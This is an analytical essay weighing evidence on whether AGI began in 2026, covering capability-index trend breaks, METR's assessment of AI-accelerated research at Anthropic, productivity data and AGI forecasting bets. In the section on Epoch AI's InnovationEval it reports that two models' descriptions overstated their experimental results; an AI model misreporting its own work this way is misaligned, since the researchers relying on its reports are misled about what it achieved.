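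Progress across Anthropic's releases in early 2026 looked faster still. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. At a doubling time of four months, that increase would take about five months. Yet Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the trend line and well within the margin of error. Measured at an 80 per cent success rate, it was on the line or just below it.

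Todd then looked at the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. It seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd suspected that the two versions used different benchmarks, but a reader replied that both charts drew on Anthropic's data, and that one merely converted the numbers to Epoch AI's scale. If the reader is right, the results differ because the charts compare Mythos with different models. Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but in line with the best models from all companies, because Anthropic had been behind.

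Todd also chose the model's time horizon at 80 per cent success as a check in advance. Extrapolating from Anthropic's index gave about six hours. METR later measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is about half that but still about three times the figure for Opus 4.6. The increase is weaker than the acceleration Todd was testing for, but it doesn't clearly refute it.

Catching up may explain more than this one case. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer splits the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. Epoch AI's table roughly supports the second date, since Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 2 to Opus 4.5 and by about 23 a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same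 benefit from training reasoning models as OpenAI had, only later. If so, a speedup at one company needn't mean that the whole field has entered a new phase.

### OpenAI's training record

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model does at this on text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

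Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A lower number means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should use this number as a shared measure of progress. He published OpenAI's own record as a first step.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

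In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to this record for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because steady growth in computing power normally produces smaller and smaller falls in loss.

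A bend in the trend may reflect slow progress before it as much as fast progress after it. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as bringing together two years of research. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and used computing power it already had. The published values fit this account fairly well. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, nearly as much as METR's first line falls from 2022 to early 2026, which leaves little decline for the three years between GPT-4 and early 2026.

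If a backlog explains the faster progress, the loss should soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out. If the faster rate lasts, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, in about five or six months. At the old rate it would take roughly three years.

Another company's record would help show whether the cause was specific to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve. Loss falls over time in both records, but the values aren't directly comparable because OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

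### Breaks at different times

The measures disagree about when progress changed speed:

| Measure | Around 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Rise per year more than doubles | No new break |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling time falls from seven months to about four | Too long to measure reliably for the best models |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | No break | Falls seven times as fast |

Benchmark scores and pretraining loss can show different trends partly because they reflect different stages of training. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This comes after pretraining, and Kaplan notes that it does not affect pretraining loss. A large gain from reinforcement learning in 2024 would therefore raise benchmark scores and leave the loss unchanged.

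It is harder to explain why the steep fall in loss in 2026 did not change the ECI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from long answers with many steps of reasoning. A model could become much better at predicting the next piece of text without improving as much at using thousands of pieces to solve a problem. METR published this on 5 December as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, so it is best treated as a suggestion to test.

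### Three objections to the scales

One objection is that none of these scales has a natural unit, so nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large a gain in intelligence as the step from 150 to 160. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a straight line into an accelerating one without changing the order of any two models. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, which is a larger increase in minutes than all earlier progress combined but only a little over one doubling on a logarithmic scale. The same model's score can also change, as Astra's has twice since September when Artificial Analysis revised its index.

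The objection is correct, but measuring a lead in months avoids part of it. Suppose a model reaches in June a score that the trend would have reached in December. Stretching the scale moves the score and the trend line together, so the lead is still six months. This works well for small leads such as Astra's, but less well for o1's, because measuring that lead requires extending the old trend line 16 months into the future, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

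Another objection is that changes in the tests could make steady progress look faster. People write benchmarks that are hard but not impossible for current models, and they drop those that have become too easy. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are especially good. Adding them could tilt the index towards what the new models do best. METR's tasks may have a similar problem, because the longer ones come from a different collection than the short ones and separate good models from weaker ones more sharply. If so, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

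The two-line pattern predicted later models well, but this doesn't rule out a shift in the tests in 2024, which could also produce one bend followed by a straight line that predicts well. A better test would give old and new models the same set of tasks, hard enough that even the best models score well below the maximum. Pretraining loss comes closest to this, since OpenAI measures every model on the same text. It shows no break in 2024, but it leaves out the stage of training in which reasoning models learn most of what sets them apart. So the 2024 acceleration is probably real in mathematics and programming, where users also saw the difference, but how large and broad it was remains doubtful.

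The last objection is that the choice of metric can create or hide a jump, and it has a history. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities". As language models grew, their accuracy on some tasks, such as arithmetic with large numbers, stayed close to zero and then rose steeply. The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rule produced many of these leaps. Suppose a model has to get five digits right, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily:

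| Chance for each digit | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% |

As models improve at arithmetic, a test that counts only completely correct answers shows a sudden jump in ability, while a test that gives credit for each correct digit shows steady improvement. The per-digit test is better for predicting later progress, but the all-or-nothing test better reflects usefulness, because an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. Useful results can therefore jump even if the model itself changes gradually.

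Averages can hide a jump. Lee gives Astra 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale and 164 on its software scale. If a point means about the same on both scales, Astra's mathematics is about five months ahead of its software engineering. Astra's overall score of 166 hides that difference, and it could hide a much larger leap in an ability that few of the benchmarks test, such as learning an unfamiliar game.

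### What a trend break can say about a beginning

A trend break shows when the speed of progress changed. If "the start of AGI" meant the point at which general progress sped up, it would fall in 2024 on the ECI, with o1 as the clearest marker. That is two years before Astra, and none of the declarations of 2020, 2023 or 2026 used that date. On OpenAI's loss record, the start would fall in February 2026, also before Astra. Neither measure has a break in September.

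This counts against Astra being a sudden leap in general ability, but not against the claim that it is AGI, because steady progress can cross a threshold too.

Finding such a crossing requires a threshold on the scale, and the ECI has no mark for human level. Testing people on the same benchmarks would not easily supply one. A single number works for language models because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. People have a different pattern of strengths, so a person could be far worse than Astra at mathematics but better at remembering last week's work. Even the index's two leaders fell short in Hong's trial of real work, so a high score alone is weak evidence of AGI.

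A break in the trend also doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be a new training method whose benefits soon run out, more computing power, or AI that speeds up its own development. Only the last would be a reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. Outsiders have trouble telling these causes apart. When METR investigated this question at Anthropic, the company removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

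A change in the trend takes time to detect. If the ECI's rate of increase doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on the day of Astra's launch, a typical leading model would not score above the forecast interval until about February 2027, because the interval widens as the forecast reaches further ahead. The scores available in December 2026 can therefore rule out a large jump at the launch, but not yet the start of a faster trend.

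## Effects on research and the economy as evidence

A system that could do most human cognitive work should change more than test scores. It should speed up research, take over paid work and eventually raise what an economy produces per hour. People who argue from such effects, for or against the claim that AGI has begun, reason as follows:

1. If AGI began on a certain date, a particular effect should appear within a certain time.
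2. If AGI has not begun, that effect is unlikely to appear by then.
3. The time has passed, and the effect has appeared or it has not.
4. So the claim gains or loses support.

The conclusion depends on how long "a certain time" is. If the effect follows AGI after $d$ years on average, with the same chance of arriving each month until it does, the chance that it is still missing after $t$ years is $e^{-t/d}$. The table shows the probability that someone should still give to AGI having begun if they started at 50 per cent, have seen no effect, and are sure that the effect would never come without AGI.

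| Average delay | After 3 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 5 years | 49% | 40% | 12% |
| 30 years | 50% | 48% | 42% |

Someone who expects a thirty-year delay can see a decade pass without effects and hardly change their mind. The delay should be shortest inside the AI companies, whose staff know the models well and often use them before the public can.

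### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed evidence on AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

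Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence for this is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Recent rate of progress, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
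| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that most of the other analyses fit the data about equally well, and some show almost no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up.

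Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting increase in the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate. Newer internal models continue the faster trend, so a single jump no longer explains the data.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speedup, but they think other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI has multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.8 on METR's central estimate, or by about 1.3 on the estimate that includes all developers. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed much of the supporting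 evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details could help other companies go faster.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, argues METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons. Companies use more training compute, and researchers find better methods that get more out of it. Let $g_c$ be the growth from compute and $g_m$ the growth from methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate and total progress doubles, methods must improve $k$ times as fast:

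$$g_c + k\,g_m = 2(g_c + g_m), \quad \text{so} \quad k = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

This gives a $k$ of 3 if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must grow by a factor of $k^2$, which is 4 to 9. Because new ideas also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that the factor is about 10.

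That is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and Cotra's result depends on how much labour is assumed to matter relative to experiments. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the 4-to-9 range would fall to about 3 to 5.

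Evidence from code points in the same direction but gives only a lower limit. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

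The weak premise here is that the effect is unlikely without AGI. Even an AI that only writes code and runs experiments could speed up research a great deal if researchers had been skipping experiments for lack of time, as one researcher told METR. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

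The acceleration is better evidence of what may come next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that an explosion in AI progress would follow. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments, which refutes the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow progress later. The evidence also comes from one company. Google DeepMind reported steady progress on its own index in October.

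### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure directly how much of its research AI does, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

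1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, from 0 for no AI to 5 for work that AI does entirely by itself.

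At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude reached at least the level of a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

Claude may have rated its own contribution too generously, and the same bias might affect every category. The rise from less than 1 per cent is harder to dismiss if Anthropic used the same method for both months. Even so, a share of tasks is a poor guide to speed. If all tasks took equally long and people had to do them one after another, finishing 26 per cent of them instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speedup would have to come from the tasks that people still lead with Claude's help.

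The choice of tasks also matters. Epoch AI drew up a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, based on published work and brainstorming, and warned that it may have missed some. A missing task, such as deciding which idea deserves a large training run, could matter a great deal if all the others have to wait for it.

### Whether AI can make a discovery by itself

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Epoch AI chose models that had never seen the paper describing it and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement.

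GPT-5.6 Sol made that attempt, while Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent. Both models' descriptions overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about their ability to invent.

One discovery is a small sample, and the bar is high because the models are compared with researchers who had succeeded. Nobody knows how many equally good teams looked for a better method and found nothing. But the test does measure how well the models decide what is worth trying, which benchmarks leave out.

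AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two further cases. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Like the InnovationEval runs, these trials tested models older than Astra.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because being able to run ten experiments quickly is valuable only if the right ones are chosen, and an agent that cannot choose well will waste them. By late 2026 AI had become an extremely productive assistant in AI research, but no test had yet shown that it could do research independently. This supports the view that AGI is coming into being more than the view that it already exists.

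### Paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the most direct economic test is to give AI jobs that people were paid to do. The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. This is a useful baseline, but it is far too old to describe Astra.

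In Hong's more recent trial, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, though the trial covers only one employer. That standard is stricter than a client's, because an employer expects an employee to learn the job and do consistently good work.

Workers report large gains from AI tools. In a survey by METR (2026), the median answers were that the tools had multiplied the value of respondents' work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large. Even if the answers are accurate, the gains may not show up in national figures. If 1 per cent of workers doubled the value of what they produce, output per hour across the economy would rise by only about 1 per cent.

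### Output, productivity and pay

Growth in total output is an ambiguous sign of AGI, because spending on data centres and other AI investment adds to it directly. This spending reflects what investors expect AI to do, and it raises output whether or not AI later meets those expectations.

Productivity is a better measure of what AI contributes. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), annual growth in output per hour was 2.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

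This figure comes too early to test the claim about Astra, because the quarter ended on 30 September, 27 days after a limited release. It is more relevant to the earlier declarations that AGI began in 2020 or 2023, because if either is right, several years of AGI have not visibly accelerated American productivity. Agüera y Arcas can accept this easily, since what he counts as early AGI was general but barely articulate. But someone who thinks AGI must transform the economy within five years cannot also date its start to 2020.

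Pay has changed more. Employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Machines replacing workers would have this effect, but there are other explanations. The share was falling long before ChatGPT. Gross income also includes the value that equipment loses through wear and ageing. AI chips lose value quickly, so a data-centre boom can reduce labour's share without replacing any workers.

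### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus worked out how to combine such figures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). By a singularity he means a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers and AI can take the place of other inputs. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily capital, including computers, can replace labour. In a standard model of production, the incomes of capital and labour are related by

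$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $a$ a constant. Suppose capital's share starts at 40 per cent and capital per worker then quadruples.

| Elasticity | How capital relates to labour | Capital's new share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Capital is a poor replacement, so labour is the bottleneck | 14% |
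| 1 | In between | 40% |
| 2 | Capital is a good replacement | 57% |

When $\sigma$ is above 1, more and cheaper computers can keep raising output even if the number of workers stays the same. Capital's share then rises towards 100 per cent and growth accelerates. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the economy depends more and more on work that machines cannot do, and growth slows however cheap computers become.

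Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear as a singularity approaches. Productivity growth should accelerate, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a growing part of capital. Using data from before the current AI boom, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

In the 2026 figures, labour's share is falling and companies are investing heavily in computers, as the theory predicts, but productivity growth is not accelerating. Acceleration is the most important sign because it is what "singularity" means here. A falling labour share has too many other possible causes to make up for the lack of acceleration. The tests are also better evidence about growth than about AGI. A system could match people at every cognitive task while construction, care and other physical work held back the economy, so a failed Nordhaus test would not refute Huang's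 claim.

### The argument from delay

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that took decades to affect productivity. The economic historian Paul David described its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were wondering why computers had done so little for growth. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

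The delay arose because the large gains from electricity required new buildings, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still worked. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because factories could then be lighter, spread over a single floor and laid out to suit the flow of work.

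A similar delay could hide the effects of AGI. Suppose that a system could save a third of the labour in half of all work. If every firm used it fully, output per hour would rise by 20 per cent. If that gain were spread evenly over five years, it would add almost 4 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which would be obvious. Over forty years, it would add about half a point, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

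Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect something closer to the slow case. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone finds a safe way to reform them. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

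If they are right, weak productivity figures are poor evidence against AGI. Their own doubts about current AI rest instead on the rejected research papers and on the "growing chasm" they see between how well models do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

The comparison with electricity is limited because an AGI, unlike a motor, could help to reorganise the firm that uses it. Firms can also hire remote workers without rebuilding anything, and a system that matched such a worker could work through the same email accounts, meetings and deadlines. The better the system, the shorter the delay should be. Firms would still need time to settle who is liable for mistakes and to learn when to trust the system, and there might not be enough chips. These reasons justify a delay of some years for office work, but hardly a delay of forty years.

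### How to fix the delay in advance

Economic evidence cannot count against the claim that AGI has begun if its supporters can always say that the effects are still to come.

This defence has a cost that its users may not notice. Let $C$ be the claim that AGI has begun and $E$ the appearance of some effect by a given date. Today's belief in $C$ must equal the average of the beliefs one would hold after seeing the effect and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each is:

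$$P(C) = P(C \mid E)\,P(E) + P(C \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Effects on research and the economy can support the claim that AGI has begun only if their absence would count against it. Anyone who treats the acceleration at Anthropic as evidence for AGI therefore has to accept that finding no acceleration would have been evidence against it.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an example of a criterion written in advance, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, for instance, more compute.

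People still disagreed about the result. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed too, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. But they disagree over a narrow range of numbers, which is much better than disagreeing over whether any number would matter.

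A similar rule for AGI should measure some delays by how widely AGI has been adopted instead of by the calendar. It would have been reasonable to expect electricity to transform productivity some years after it began supplying half of factory power, but not when it supplied 5 per cent. The schedule below is an example for a claim that AGI, meaning a system that can do most cognitive work, began in September 2026.

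| Where to look | What would count against the claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Experts still reject nearly all the answers that AI finds alone to open research questions | End of 2027 |
| Remote work | Clients would accept fewer than half of AI's projects in a broad sample | End of 2028 |
| Firms that use AI for most office work | Output per hour has risen no more than at similar firms | Two years after adoption |
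| The US economy | Productivity growth has averaged less than 3 per cent a year | Five years after half of office work relies on AI |

The deadlines for research and remote work are short because neither requires society to reorganise. If a system missed them, that would suggest it lacks the ability, whatever firms and regulators do. The deadlines for firms and the whole economy are counted from adoption, to allow for the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

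Adoption needs its own deadline, or the supporter could wait for it forever. If an AI could do the work of most office staff at a tenth of the cost, employers would have a strong reason to use it. If few of them do so by 2035, with enough chips available and no law preventing it, the most likely explanation would be that the AI can't do the work.

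## Bets, forecasting questions and panels that could settle the matter

A deadline for AGI matters only if someone has agreed to check whether it was met. People who bet on AI, or make a contract depend on it, have to agree in advance on *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding who was right. These should specify the system, the test, the date, the judge and how to treat ambiguous results.

Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" gave a date but didn't define "smarter". *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, rates it mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. That forecast was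 plainly false. His test was clear, but it didn't measure generality, because a program could pass it and be useless at everything else.

The terms of a bet made in August 2026 don't mention AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. The two sides count growth from the previous peak. Otherwise a recovery from a slump could decide the bet, because output that falls from 100 to 86 and returns to 100 within a year has grown by 16 per cent.

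AGI could arrive without MacAskill's side winning. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4 per cent, though only 35 people contributed.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has had two questions about the arrival of AGI open since 2020. The stricter one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A copy on a prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the criteria in full. One unified system must be able to:

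1. pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine;
2. control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions;
3. average at least 90 per cent on a set of exam questions from many fields, with at least 75 per cent in every field;
4. solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

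A demonstration of all four would resolve the question. So would a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by a committee made up of the question's author, Matthew Barnett, and two AI experts he chooses. Brockman's remarks in September were not such a statement because he never claimed that Astra met the criteria. The question is still open.

The rule suits the hindsight claim because the answer is the date the developers first described the system and its capabilities in public, even if the judges recognise it as AGI only later. A committee that met in 2029 could therefore date AGI to September 2026.

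The forecasts have moved back and forth:

| When forecasters gave the estimate | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

The latest Metaculus estimate is almost identical to the one from early 2025, and it puts AGI more than three years after Astra. This is weaker evidence against Brockman and Huang than it appears, because the question's criteria require a robot that can build a model car, and neither man claimed that Astra could do that. The forecast combines expectations about AI's cognitive abilities with expectations about robotics, and the two can't be separated using the median alone.

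The easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In December 2024 its median date was 11 December 2026. That date then moved nine months further away, even though AI improved greatly. The question's criteria help explain why. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that AI had met all of them except one about a 1984 Atari game, Blockchain News reported. However, different models had met the other criteria, and the question requires a single system to meet them all. AI companies gain little from training their best model to play the game, so the forecast may depend as much on whether anyone tries as on what AI can do.

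Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who foresee an event correctly but lose their bet on a technicality. Someone who forecast AGI for 2027 could lose this way if AI did all office work by then but no robot had assembled the model Ferrari that the forecasting question requires.

### Markets on an announcement

Other questions depend only on what OpenAI announces, not on a test. A market on the betting site Polymarket pays out if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* gives the market's rules, which use official information from OpenAI as the main source but also accept a consensus of credible reporting.

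Such a rule should have provided for a case like Brockman's, in which a company's president speaks only for himself but some news reports announce AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which put the market's price at 12 per cent in early June, notes that the rule has no tie-break for sources that disagree. "No" is the better reading, because a personal opinion is not a company announcement, but a trader who bet on "Yes" could cite the news reports to argue otherwise.

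In a similar market, OpenAI itself verifies the outcome. In April 2026, traders gave a 15 per cent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 and a 44 per cent chance that it would do so before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. The traders are forecasting an announcement, which OpenAI could make at any time without changing its models.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

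Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a more serious attempt to settle the matter with a bet they agreed on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even, but both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet decides only who chooses the charity.

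In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage address several problems that Metaculus's rule leaves unresolved. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, for instance a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. A panel acceptable to both has broad discretion and can take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, so progress in robotics can't decide the result.

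The panel's verdict is not due until after the deadline. The last column below is an estimate of how things stand in late 2026.

| Task | Level | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Probably met |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the text | Ordinary adult | Probably met |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Open |
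| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Probably met |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The very best | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | The very best | Arguable |
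| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | The very best | Probably met |

Some of these estimates rest on firmer evidence than others. The evidence for the last task is Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof. An amendment to the bet makes this task harder by requiring 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields, but it also limits the test to proofs that build on mathematics already in computer libraries. The Navier–Stokes proof is also the best candidate for a discovery of Nobel calibre, though the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery and how much human help "little or no human involvement" allows. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but that test consists of small turn-based puzzles, while the bet's task covers "almost any" video game. The legal brief is easier than it looks, because the permitted tailoring could include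 a program that looks up every cited case.

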